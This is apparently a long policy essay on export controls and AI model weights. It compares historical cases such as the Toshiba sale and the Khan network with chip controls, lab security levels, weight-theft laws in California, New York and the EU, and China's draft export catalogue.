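
CoCom learned of the deal only in late 1985, years after the machines had reached Leningrad, from a letter by an employee of a trading company involved in it. Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine about it, accepted its denial and dropped the matter until the United States pressed them to reopen it. The scandal became public in 1987. Two Toshiba Machine executives received suspended sentences, and Congress barred imports from both companies for three years.

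The damage is harder to establish. American officials blamed the sale for quieter submarines and said regaining the lost advantage would cost billions of dollars. But Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the 1970s, and the spy John Walker had been selling US Navy secrets to Moscow, including evidence of how easily the Americans could hear Soviet submarines. Norwegian police also concluded that companies in other Western countries had supplied the Soviet Union with comparable equipment. If so, companies had been breaking CoCom's control for years before Toshiba Machine did. Either way, the other members' restraint achieved little once one company had delivered four machines.

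### Nuclear technology

In March 1963, when four states had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. By the end of the 1970s, six states had tested a nuclear device, and Israel almost certainly had weapons too. Today there are nine nuclear powers, not counting South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them.

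The basic physics of nuclear weapons was public, and even the engineering secrets leaked. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He copied designs for its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the uranium needed for a bomb from the far more common kind. In late 1975 he went home with the drawings, knowing who made the parts. Pakistan bought many components from European companies, often ones that no control list named. Within about ten years of his return, Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium.

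Khan then resold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network supplied designs and components through front companies and workshops in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia. It lasted until 2003, when American and allied agencies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The controls had failed seriously, and intelligence work rather than licensing ended the network.

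Even so, none of the buyers got a bomb quickly from what Khan sold them. Libya had only small test installations when it gave up its programme in December 2003. Iran acquired its first designs in 1987. In April 2006 it announced that it had enriched uranium in a chain of 164 centrifuges, still far too few to make material for a bomb in a reasonable time. North Korea used plutonium from its own reactor for its first test. A state with good drawings still has to build thousands of precise machines, keep them spinning for months and hide the plant.

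Export controls only partly explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could have built them but relied on American protection, and most states signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. Many never wanted a bomb. For those that did, the controls slowed every step and gave other governments time to bribe, threaten or sabotage them. Libya was delayed long enough for these efforts to end its program.

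### Features that separate success from failure

The nuclear controls worked best, even though the central secret they protected had been stolen. Buyers still needed physical equipment that was hard to make. This seems to be the most important difference from encryption, where a copy of the program was the finished product. Programs were so easy to copy that Norwegian activists with a scanner could undo a restriction on a whole industry.

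The number of suppliers matters because a buyer needs only one. A government trying to control encryption in 1999 would have needed companies in 35 other countries to cooperate. CoCom had to watch far fewer makers of nine-axis mills, yet one of them was enough to defeat its control. Governments that agree to control a technology therefore also have to be willing to inspect suppliers and punish violations. They also have to agree on what the control is for, as the spyware licences show.

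Early detection gives governments a chance to respond to a violation. An enrichment plant is large and leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can find, so they may discover a violation before there is a bomb. A milling machine in a closed shipyard may run for years before anyone outside notices. Encrypted traffic is easy to spot, but anyone sending it already has the encryption that the controls were supposed to deny them.

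The table applies these five features to the historical cases, to closed weights and to AI chips.

| Item | Physical bottleneck | Suppliers | Cost of copying | Visibility of use | Agreement among suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | None | Hundreds of companies | Almost nothing | Low until too late | Partial |
| Spyware | None | Dozens of companies | Low, but fresh exploits are expensive | Low | On the list, but not on who may buy |
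| Machine tools | Strong | A few companies | High | Low | Formal, with weak checks |
| Centrifuges | Strong | Few designers, many makers of parts | High | Fairly high | Broad, with inspections |
| Closed weights | None, apart from the chips to run them | A handful of companies | Almost nothing | Low | None |
| AI chips | Strong | Very few companies | Very high | Moderate in large data centres | Partial |

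Four cases are too few to separate the effects of each feature, and physical goods tend to score well on several features at once. Still, model weights resemble encryption software on most features, and chips resemble centrifuges.

### Weights

Opponents of controls on AI models often cite the encryption case. A commentary by Matthew Eitel for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, notes that the Center for Data Innovation uses it to warn against restricting open-source AI. The comparison is sound for weights that are already public, because no later rule can retrieve the copies.

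The comparison with encryption works less well for closed weights, because new suppliers can't appear as easily. A doctoral student wrote the encryption program Snuffle, and foreign companies could use published mathematics to make products as good as the American ones. A company that wants to match a frontier model must pay for the training run, and Mistral needed thousands of chips to train Large 4. Printing the weights in a book to avoid the control would also be impractical, since a trillion-weight model would fill about 700 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. A control on closed weights therefore starts from a stronger position than the encryption rules did, but it loses that advantage when someone steals the weights or publishes a comparable model's.

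Stealing model weights would also help a thief more than stealing centrifuge drawings helped Khan. The drawings showed how to build a machine that would produce weapons material only after years of work. Model weights are the finished product, and a thief with enough rented chips could be using them within an hour. Nuclear controls could still work after a design was stolen because they also restricted the equipment needed to build it. The only comparable control on the use of stolen weights is restricting access to chips.

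The spyware case is more relevant to hosted access. Apple and Google keep repairing the flaws that spyware exploits, so customers depend on the spyware vendor for new exploits, and the vendor can cut them off. An AI developer can also cut off its hosted users, but the Hacking Team and NSO sales suggest that this power is useful only to the extent that companies and governments are willing to use it. The American experience with the 2015 proposal also illustrates the risk of defining controls too broadly. Defenders and attackers can both use capable models to find software flaws, so a definition broad enough to cover attackers could easily require defenders to obtain licences.

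An international control on model weights would have some of the same limits as earlier controls. SIPRI suggests adding specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or European Union control lists. But Wassenaar members generally exempt software in the public domain, and any new entry on the Wassenaar list would need Russia's consent. China, whose companies publish some of the most capable open weights, is not a member.

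### Chips

Unlike model weights, chips cannot be downloaded, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Those companies are therefore easier to supervise than the world's encryption programmers were. But the Toshiba case shows that a false description on an export form can get controlled goods out of a country, and chips are easier to smuggle than milling machines because they are much smaller.

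The nuclear analogy has other weaknesses. Inspectors can treat undeclared highly enriched uranium as evidence of a weapons programme, because it has few civilian uses. But a rack of AI chips looks much the same from outside whether it is running a hospital's software or a hacking group's model. Companies worldwide also want chips for ordinary business, so controls on chips burden far more people than controls on centrifuges do. And a buyer who cannot import chips may be able to rent them by the hour in another country, which no one could do with a centrifuge plant.

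A chip control that kept a state from training a given model today would also probably stop working for that model much sooner than nuclear controls stopped working for the bomb. A given bomb needs a fixed amount of enriched uranium, and a state that lacks it in one decade will still lack it in the next unless it builds a plant. But at the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a model of fixed ability would fall by a factor of roughly 33,000 in ten years, though no one knows whether the trend will last that long.

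Chip controls have one advantage over CoCom's controls. Four milling machines could serve a shipyard for decades, but training a competitive model takes thousands of chips, and a laboratory that wants to keep up must keep buying newer ones, so a single smuggled shipment helps it little. However, 16 chips, which would fit in the back of a van, are enough to run a copy of a trillion-weight model.

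## Theft of weights and laws that require better security

Requiring an export licence does little to prevent theft. A hacker who sends stolen weights abroad breaks export-control law as well as the laws against hacking and theft, but one more charge is unlikely to deter someone who has already risked the others. To reduce theft, legislators must either punish the people who steal weights or profit from them, or require AI companies to make the weights harder to steal.

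### Penalties for thieves

In the United States, a thief would mainly face the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. It carries up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret, and up to fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The weights of a closed model would almost certainly count as a trade secret if the owner had taken reasonable measures to protect them.

The best-known AI prosecution under the Act was over the theft of Google's confidential files about its AI chips and data centres, not model weights. From May 2022, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied the files to a personal account while he was secretly involved with Chinese technology companies. He pasted the material into the notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, a method that got past Google's monitoring for more than a year but would not have worked for a terabyte of weights. In January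 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

Ding lived in California, where the FBI could arrest him. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but a decade later none had stood trial. Foreign officers are easier to arrest when they travel. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft-engine secrets, and extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2022. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

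Under a law signed in January 2023, the president must also impose sanctions on foreign people and companies that knowingly profit from major thefts of American trade secrets. Sanctions could worry a company that hoped to sell a product built on stolen weights to customers in Europe or America, but an intelligence service that used the weights in secret would have little to lose.

### Known leaks of weights

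RAND knew of at least one case, "and arguably two", in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a peer-to-peer download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were soon running and adapting the models on their own computers.

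In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both leaks began with a copy that the developer had given to someone else, so nobody needed to break into the developer's own systems.

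In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI and copied employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, and the breach became widely known only in 2024.

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

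### RAND's five security levels

Since the threat of prison will not stop a foreign intelligence service, much depends on how well the company guards its model weights. RAND's study, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, sorts 38 attack techniques into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen or guessed credentials, defeating the access-control system, and bypassing it through a misconfiguration or a forgotten copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and similar ways into isolated networks, physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff.

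Some of these techniques need little money or skill. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a device. It also describes the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update. Strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker who can bribe a cleaner may not need to get through the firewall.

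RAND's five security levels are cumulative, so a company at one level has also carried out the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
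| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, narrow interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in most of their operations | Hardware limits on outbound data, confidential computing | Four |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that of top-secret information | Eight |

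RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the corresponding attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5, the top level. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and differed over details of the third. They disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. A legislator who wrote RAND's list into law would therefore have strong expert support for the measures against criminals, but much weaker support for those against states. RAND did not offer the levels as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

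### Fewer copies and fewer insiders

A company can start by keeping fewer copies of a model's weights, since it has to guard each one. LLaMA and Miqu leaked after their developers shared copies outside the company. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of central, monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. A narrow software interface would ease this conflict by letting researchers run or study a model without being able to copy its weights.

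A trusted employee may still abuse that access, or an attacker may take over the employee's computer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of vetting and monitoring that become stricter as a person gets closer to the weights. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they would work in pairs. The document is a first draft from a non-profit task force, with contributions from senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

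Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing partly addresses this by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected area of the processor, which releases the key only to software it has checked. Even someone who controls the rest of the machine should be unable to read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in 2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use with large models. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection depends partly on the host computer's main processor. Vendors also do not claim that commercial designs can withstand an attacker who physically tampers with the chip.

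### Limits on outbound data

A limit on total outbound traffic can protect the weights even after an attacker has got past every other defence. At one megabit per second, copying a trillion-weight model would take about 97 days instead of 14 minutes (8.4 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 8.4 million seconds). The limit has to be in hardware, because an attacker who controls the computers could switch off a software limit.

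The delay is useful only if the company is likely to notice the intruder within that time. An attacker could also compress the weights to half a byte each and finish in about 49 days. To make the uncompressed copy take two years, the company would have to lower the limit to about 0.13 megabits per second. It would also need searches and guards to stop people from carrying the weights out on a drive.

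The limit also slows legitimate traffic. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words of plain text, enough for a thousand researchers who each receive 20 words a second. A public service that sends its customers a million words a second needs about 48 megabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the file in two days. This probably helps to explain the "heated debate" among RAND's experts. Some called such limits an incredibly useful tool, while others called them ineffective and ruinous to normal use, and both groups may be right about different systems.

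Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest ways to shrink those outputs, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. Under their design, a laboratory that trains one model across several distant sites would exceed the limit on outgoing data and might have to carry the data between sites on encrypted drives.

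### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at SL3 or just below it, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) repeats comments that two former US officials made to the newspaper. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully" at SL3, well below what they would need against a state such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

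Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that governments and companies needed to cooperate. It also accepted that it had to invest more in defending against advanced state threats, according to the Greek news site Newsit. OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said it used several layers of protection, including AI.

Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques. It also said that no leading developer had reached the level required. That admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating, at least for Anthropic. All of this shows that a capable state would have a good chance of stealing the weights if it tried, but not that anyone has stolen them.

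By RAND's definitions, a company that fully meets SL3 can probably keep out criminal syndicates but not leading state-sponsored groups. The protection against criminals may weaken. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources, so a gang might become able to carry out attacks that once required a government agency.

Better security would also slow the companies down. Rosen said they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access. A company that took these steps while its competitors did not could fall behind, which is a reason to impose the same duty on every company.

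### Security duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, these developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not define "unreleased", but the term should cover closed models that are already on sale, because customers never receive the weights.

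SB 53 does not prescribe particular security practices. A developer could promise SL2, deliver it and comply fully. Because it must follow the framework it publishes, it has a reason to promise less than it hopes to achieve. The public may be unable to judge the promise because the developer can redact details to protect its security, though it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

A stolen model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and used it quietly, the company would not have to report the theft under that clause. Another clause covers catastrophic harm, including property losses above $1 billion, but it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so it probably would not cover hackers who used a stolen model as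 a tool. An analysis for the California Legislature lists late amendments that narrowed certain kinds of incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York at first went further. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". A court could have ruled on whether a company's protections were reasonable. The original Act also required companies to report unauthorised access to weights, according to Mondaq, apparently even if no one had been hurt.

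But the governor had negotiated a replacement with lawmakers, and that version takes effect in January 2027. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original provisions and largely copies California's. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also copies California's condition about death or injury, so the shorter deadline doesn't apply to the most likely kind of state theft.

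### The European rules

The EU AI Act sets an external security standard for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that developers may show compliance with the Act by other means.

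A company that signs the Code sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop, and then chooses measures to match. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, these measures include protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. The goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to SL3. Whether it must also cover foreign intelligence services depends on the threats the company can expect, given what its model can do.

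The Code exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The abandoned American control on closed weights used the same reasoning but compared training computation rather than capabilities, so the Code is less likely to exempt a closed model that is worth stealing.

| Law | Standard for protecting weights | Deadline for reporting a theft | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
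| California SB 53 | The developer's own published framework | 15 days, if it causes death or injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The developer's own framework, described in detail | 72 hours, if it causes death or injury | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Adequate" protection, with a Security Goal under the Code | Five days under the Code, for a serious breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

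For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, enough to affect a decision about whether to rebuild a data centre, while a $1 million fine would be too small. But the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules only since August 2026, and "adequate" could mean anything from SL3 to SL5 until regulators or courts define it.

### Federal bills

Congress has considered stronger rules but has not passed them. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would, like California's law, require large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of their weights. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), a Commerce Department official would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and the very largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organisations to check their work. If the official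 required SL4, the bill could do what neither state law does, but the official could also set a minimum that every company already meets.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in September, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to powerful models before release, to test whether they could help with cyberattacks or weapons. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reported that month that the bill had not reached a floor vote. The government would learn from these tests which models a foreign state would most want to steal, but the tests themselves would not make the models harder to steal.

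### Whether a company can reach SL5 without the state

One objection to a law requiring SL5 is that no private company can meet that standard. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that SL5 requires isolated facilities at secure locations and counterintelligence support against infiltration, which only a government can provide. It adds that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the country rather than the company.

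If companies underinvest in security because others get the benefit, governments have an ordinary reason to regulate them, as they do with factories that pollute. The harder problem is that companies lack government powers. A company can interview a job applicant's references, but it cannot search intelligence files for contact with a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues describe their own vetting scheme as the closest feasible private substitute for government clearances and leave open whether it would be enough.

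A government could share much of what companies lack. Thiergart and colleagues mention encryption devices certified by the NSA, a government programme for trusted chip manufacturing, and classified contracts as a route to better vetting. Nevo, who led RAND's original study, has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5. These proposals answer the objection only if the government adopts them, because companies could not meet the statutory duty without that help.

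SL5 may also be the wrong requirement for a model on sale. The task force's network has no outside connections, so nobody could sell access to a model inside it over the internet. The draft is mainly for a laboratory whose models do much of its own research and provide more value internally than through customers. RAND said in 2024 that protecting a model in public use to the same standard would need further research and new hardware. If legislators required SL5 for every closed frontier model today, they would in effect ban the sale of those models.

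Governments could more realistically require SL4 for the most capable models on sale and prepare for SL5 where developers keep models to themselves. RAND expected companies to need help from the national-security community to reach SL5, but did not say the same of SL4. The task force wants laboratories to have the ability to switch to SL5 within six months, and wants that ability in place by 2028 or 2029. Preparation has to start early because the necessary buildings and chips take years to plan. A government that waited for a confirmed theft before acting could protect only later models.

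## Published weights and developers outside the law's reach

Even perfect security would protect only the weights that a developer wants to keep private. On June 13, 2026, the day after Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, the Chinese company Z.ai published its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. Anyone who had just lost access to Fable could download GLM-5.2 that weekend. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai advertised "borderless access".

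### Copies that nobody can recall

Z.ai could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2 the way Anthropic withdrew Fable, because every download of published weights creates a separate copy and the developer does not know where most copies are. Even a very large model can take less than an hour to copy, so a government that discovered a dangerous ability the morning after a release would be too late to stop copies from spreading.

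A government could still order the developer to delete the weights and ask other websites to remove them. Meta asked websites to remove LLaMA after it leaked in 2023, but people went on using the model. A bank will stop running a model if it loses the legal right to do so, but an attacker can keep using a copy without permission. The developer also can't fix copies that attackers already have. It can train a better-behaved version, but attackers can keep the old one.

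Modified versions make published weights even harder to recall. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face build on them. The download count overstates the number of users, since one machine may download the same file repeatedly. Each derivative keeps much of the original's ability, often under a new name, and a search for the original file would miss it.

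A law against publishing dangerous weights therefore has to apply before release and in every country with a capable developer, because an extortion gang can use a model from Hangzhou, Paris or California. The publisher does not need to have trained the model from scratch. A day after Z.ai's release, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Qwen.

### How far open models trail closed ones

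The best open-weight models of 2026 were months behind the best closed ones, though estimates vary. In May CAISI, a Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind the frontier. In July, according to National Law Review, it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which it described as about six months older. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, showed no lag on a major coding leaderboard, where it ranked above both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the five-week-old Fable 5.

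Part of the disagreement comes from differences in comparison methods and dates. CAISI compared DeepSeek's model with the frontier as a whole, but GLM-5.2 with one earlier model. Because the frontier advances in jumps, these methods can give different answers even for the same model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, a little over four months before GLM-5.2, so the six-month gap is apparently the rounded time from that release to CAISI's evaluation in July.

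The choice of tests used to measure the lag matters more. A coding leaderboard measures one skill, and a developer can train for a well-known test. An overall rating averages many skills and can hide a large gap in one of them. The useful figure for someone worried about hackers would be the lag on hacking tasks alone. It could be longer or shorter than the general lag, because a model that writes excellent programs may still fail at the long series of steps needed to break into a network.

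Comparing open models only with closed models on general sale understates their distance from the most capable model in existence, because Anthropic reserved Mythos for governments and selected companies. The evaluators also have a stake in the results. CAISI belongs to the department that administers export controls, and companies publicise the leaderboards they win.

I put most weight on CAISI's overall ratings, because developers can easily prepare a model for a single leaderboard. The ratings imply that a perfect control on closed models would have delayed an attacker's access to models of the same general ability by roughly half a year in 2026, and possibly much less for coding.

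### What a government can require of its own developers

A government has real power over developers within its borders. It could require a licence to publish the weights of models above some level of ability, or make developers test a model for dangerous skills and wait for the results before publishing. It could also demand a staged release, in which vetted researchers get the weights first, though LLaMA's weights leaked during such a release.

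China requires developers to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before they offer AI services to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had done so by the end of 2025, which shows that pre-release review need not stop an industry. But the review applies to services offered in China, and it did not keep Chinese companies from publishing some of the world's most capable weights.

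Licensing fits badly with open publication. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the open access that makes such models useful. It adds that the controls would probably hold back American developers while doing little about foreign risks, and would barely reduce misuse at home. It recommends judging models one at a time instead.

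The objection about foreign risks depends on who has the best open model. If an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of every other open model, an American licence requirement could keep its capabilities from attackers until a foreign developer published a match. In mid-2026 the leading open models were Chinese, so the requirement would mostly have stopped Americans from publishing weaker ones.

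### Whether weights are speech

An American licensing law would also have to comply with the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

The argument that model weights are speech starts from two encryption cases, *Bernstein* and *Junger*, in which judges protected source code as speech. Researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them. The Supreme Court also said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of prescription records, that creating and disseminating information is speech.

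The opposing argument is that nobody writes weights and hardly anyone can read them. A training program computes them, and another program uses them to produce text. Unlike a prescription record, which informs the person who reads it, a weights file does very little until somebody runs it. That makes it more like object code, on which the *Bernstein* judges expressed no opinion. A court could reasonably describe a weights file by what it communicates or by what it can do, and the ruling may depend on which description the court chooses.

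If weights are speech, a rule that makes a developer get permission before publishing them is a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case, the Supreme Court required three safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, the courts must rule promptly, and the government must go to court to defend a refusal and carry the burden of proof. A licensing law for weights could meet these conditions if it had measurable criteria and gave the agency, say, 30 days to decide. An is-informed letter with no published standard and no end date would fall far short of them.

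The government might still lose on the substance, because even for rules aimed at what code does rather than what it expresses, it must show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it directly and materially. The *Junger* court applied this test to encryption software. A licence requirement for models no more capable than GLM-5.2 would have trouble passing it, because an attacker who was denied an American model could download the Chinese one. A requirement limited to models clearly more dangerous than anything already published would be much easier to defend and would burden far fewer people who want to publish.

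### China's Announcement No. 48

Chinese ministries face no comparable check from the courts. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI. The draft would ban exports of six and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

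From the same day until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register exports of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry beforehand. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists four triggers: a transfer of ownership abroad, permission for someone abroad to use technology located in China, a change of control to a foreign owner, and anything else the ministry specifies. The duty also covers exports already under way on October 16. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example, and stress that registering a technology is different from obtaining a licence for it.

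The announcement does not make clear whether a company must register before posting weights publicly. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests this may refer to open releases. If it does, the ministry would learn of a major release in advance, which American officials have no general legal way to do.

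The draft restriction covers a large model's weights and other core technology, such as its source code, architecture and training methods. It would apply if the model met any one of three thresholds:

- training with at least 10²⁶ operations,
- at least two trillion parameters (another word for weights), or
- a place in the global top ten for some capability at the time of export.

The computing threshold would not have covered any model released by October 20. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. The size threshold of two trillion parameters would cover more, since four Chinese models exceeded it, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. No model from DeepSeek or Z.ai did, although both companies released some of the year's strongest open models. The Straits Times' *China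 plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, but a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping its model just below two trillion.

Those companies would have to worry about the top-ten test instead. The draft does not name a ranking body, and it counts rankings for overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and how often people use a model. A cheap, popular model could therefore qualify without being especially capable. Because the test applies at the time of export, a developer might also avoid it by delaying export for a few months, until newer models had pushed its own out of the top ten.

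The draft excludes AI technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. K3 has more than two trillion parameters, but the controls would not cover its published weights. ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rules are final.

A first release after that date would be an export, but the requirements would apparently be light. The Commerce Ministry promised "automatic licences" and similar relief for open releases, so a company could usually export as soon as it had filed, according to answers to reporters reprinted in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, so the result for the same model depends on how it is supplied.

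| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves already published weights online | No control |
| Publishes new weights | Licence, with automatic approval or similar relief |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Runs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No control |
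| Supplies a lightweight version for a user's own device | No control |

The Chinese draft treats hosted access in nearly the opposite way to Commerce's order against Anthropic. A foreign hacker could keep using the model online, but the supplier would need a licence before a foreign hospital could install it on its own machines. This makes more sense as a way to keep the technology in Chinese hands than as a measure against misuse, though a hosted service can at least close the hacker's account.

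The bans address attackers more directly. They would cover AI systems that generate malicious code and adapt it to avoid detection, if the systems meet set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ministry said that such technology could endanger national and human security in the hands of "non-state actors". Automatic licences would not be available for banned technology. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that happened to be very good at writing such code, and this may matter more than anything else in the draft.

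A lot also depends on how automatically officials grant the licences. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether they will be little more than paperwork or a new means of control over open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply, but is not doing so now. The licences could be paperwork at first and a means of control later, since officials who approve every filing this year will have the forms and the legal authority to refuse one next year.

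The comment period closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on December 1, describes the scope as undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, calls the amendment a proposal. Both firms seem to have written their notes during the consultation, so the notes are weak evidence that no final catalogue had come out. The registration duty continues until a final catalogue takes effect.

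### American and Chinese controls together

If only the United States or only China restricts open models, attackers can still download the other country's. If both governments stopped their developers from publishing models above some level of hacking ability, criminals and hackers in other countries would lose the two largest sources of such models. They could still use weights that people have already downloaded, models published in third countries, and models that companies host online.

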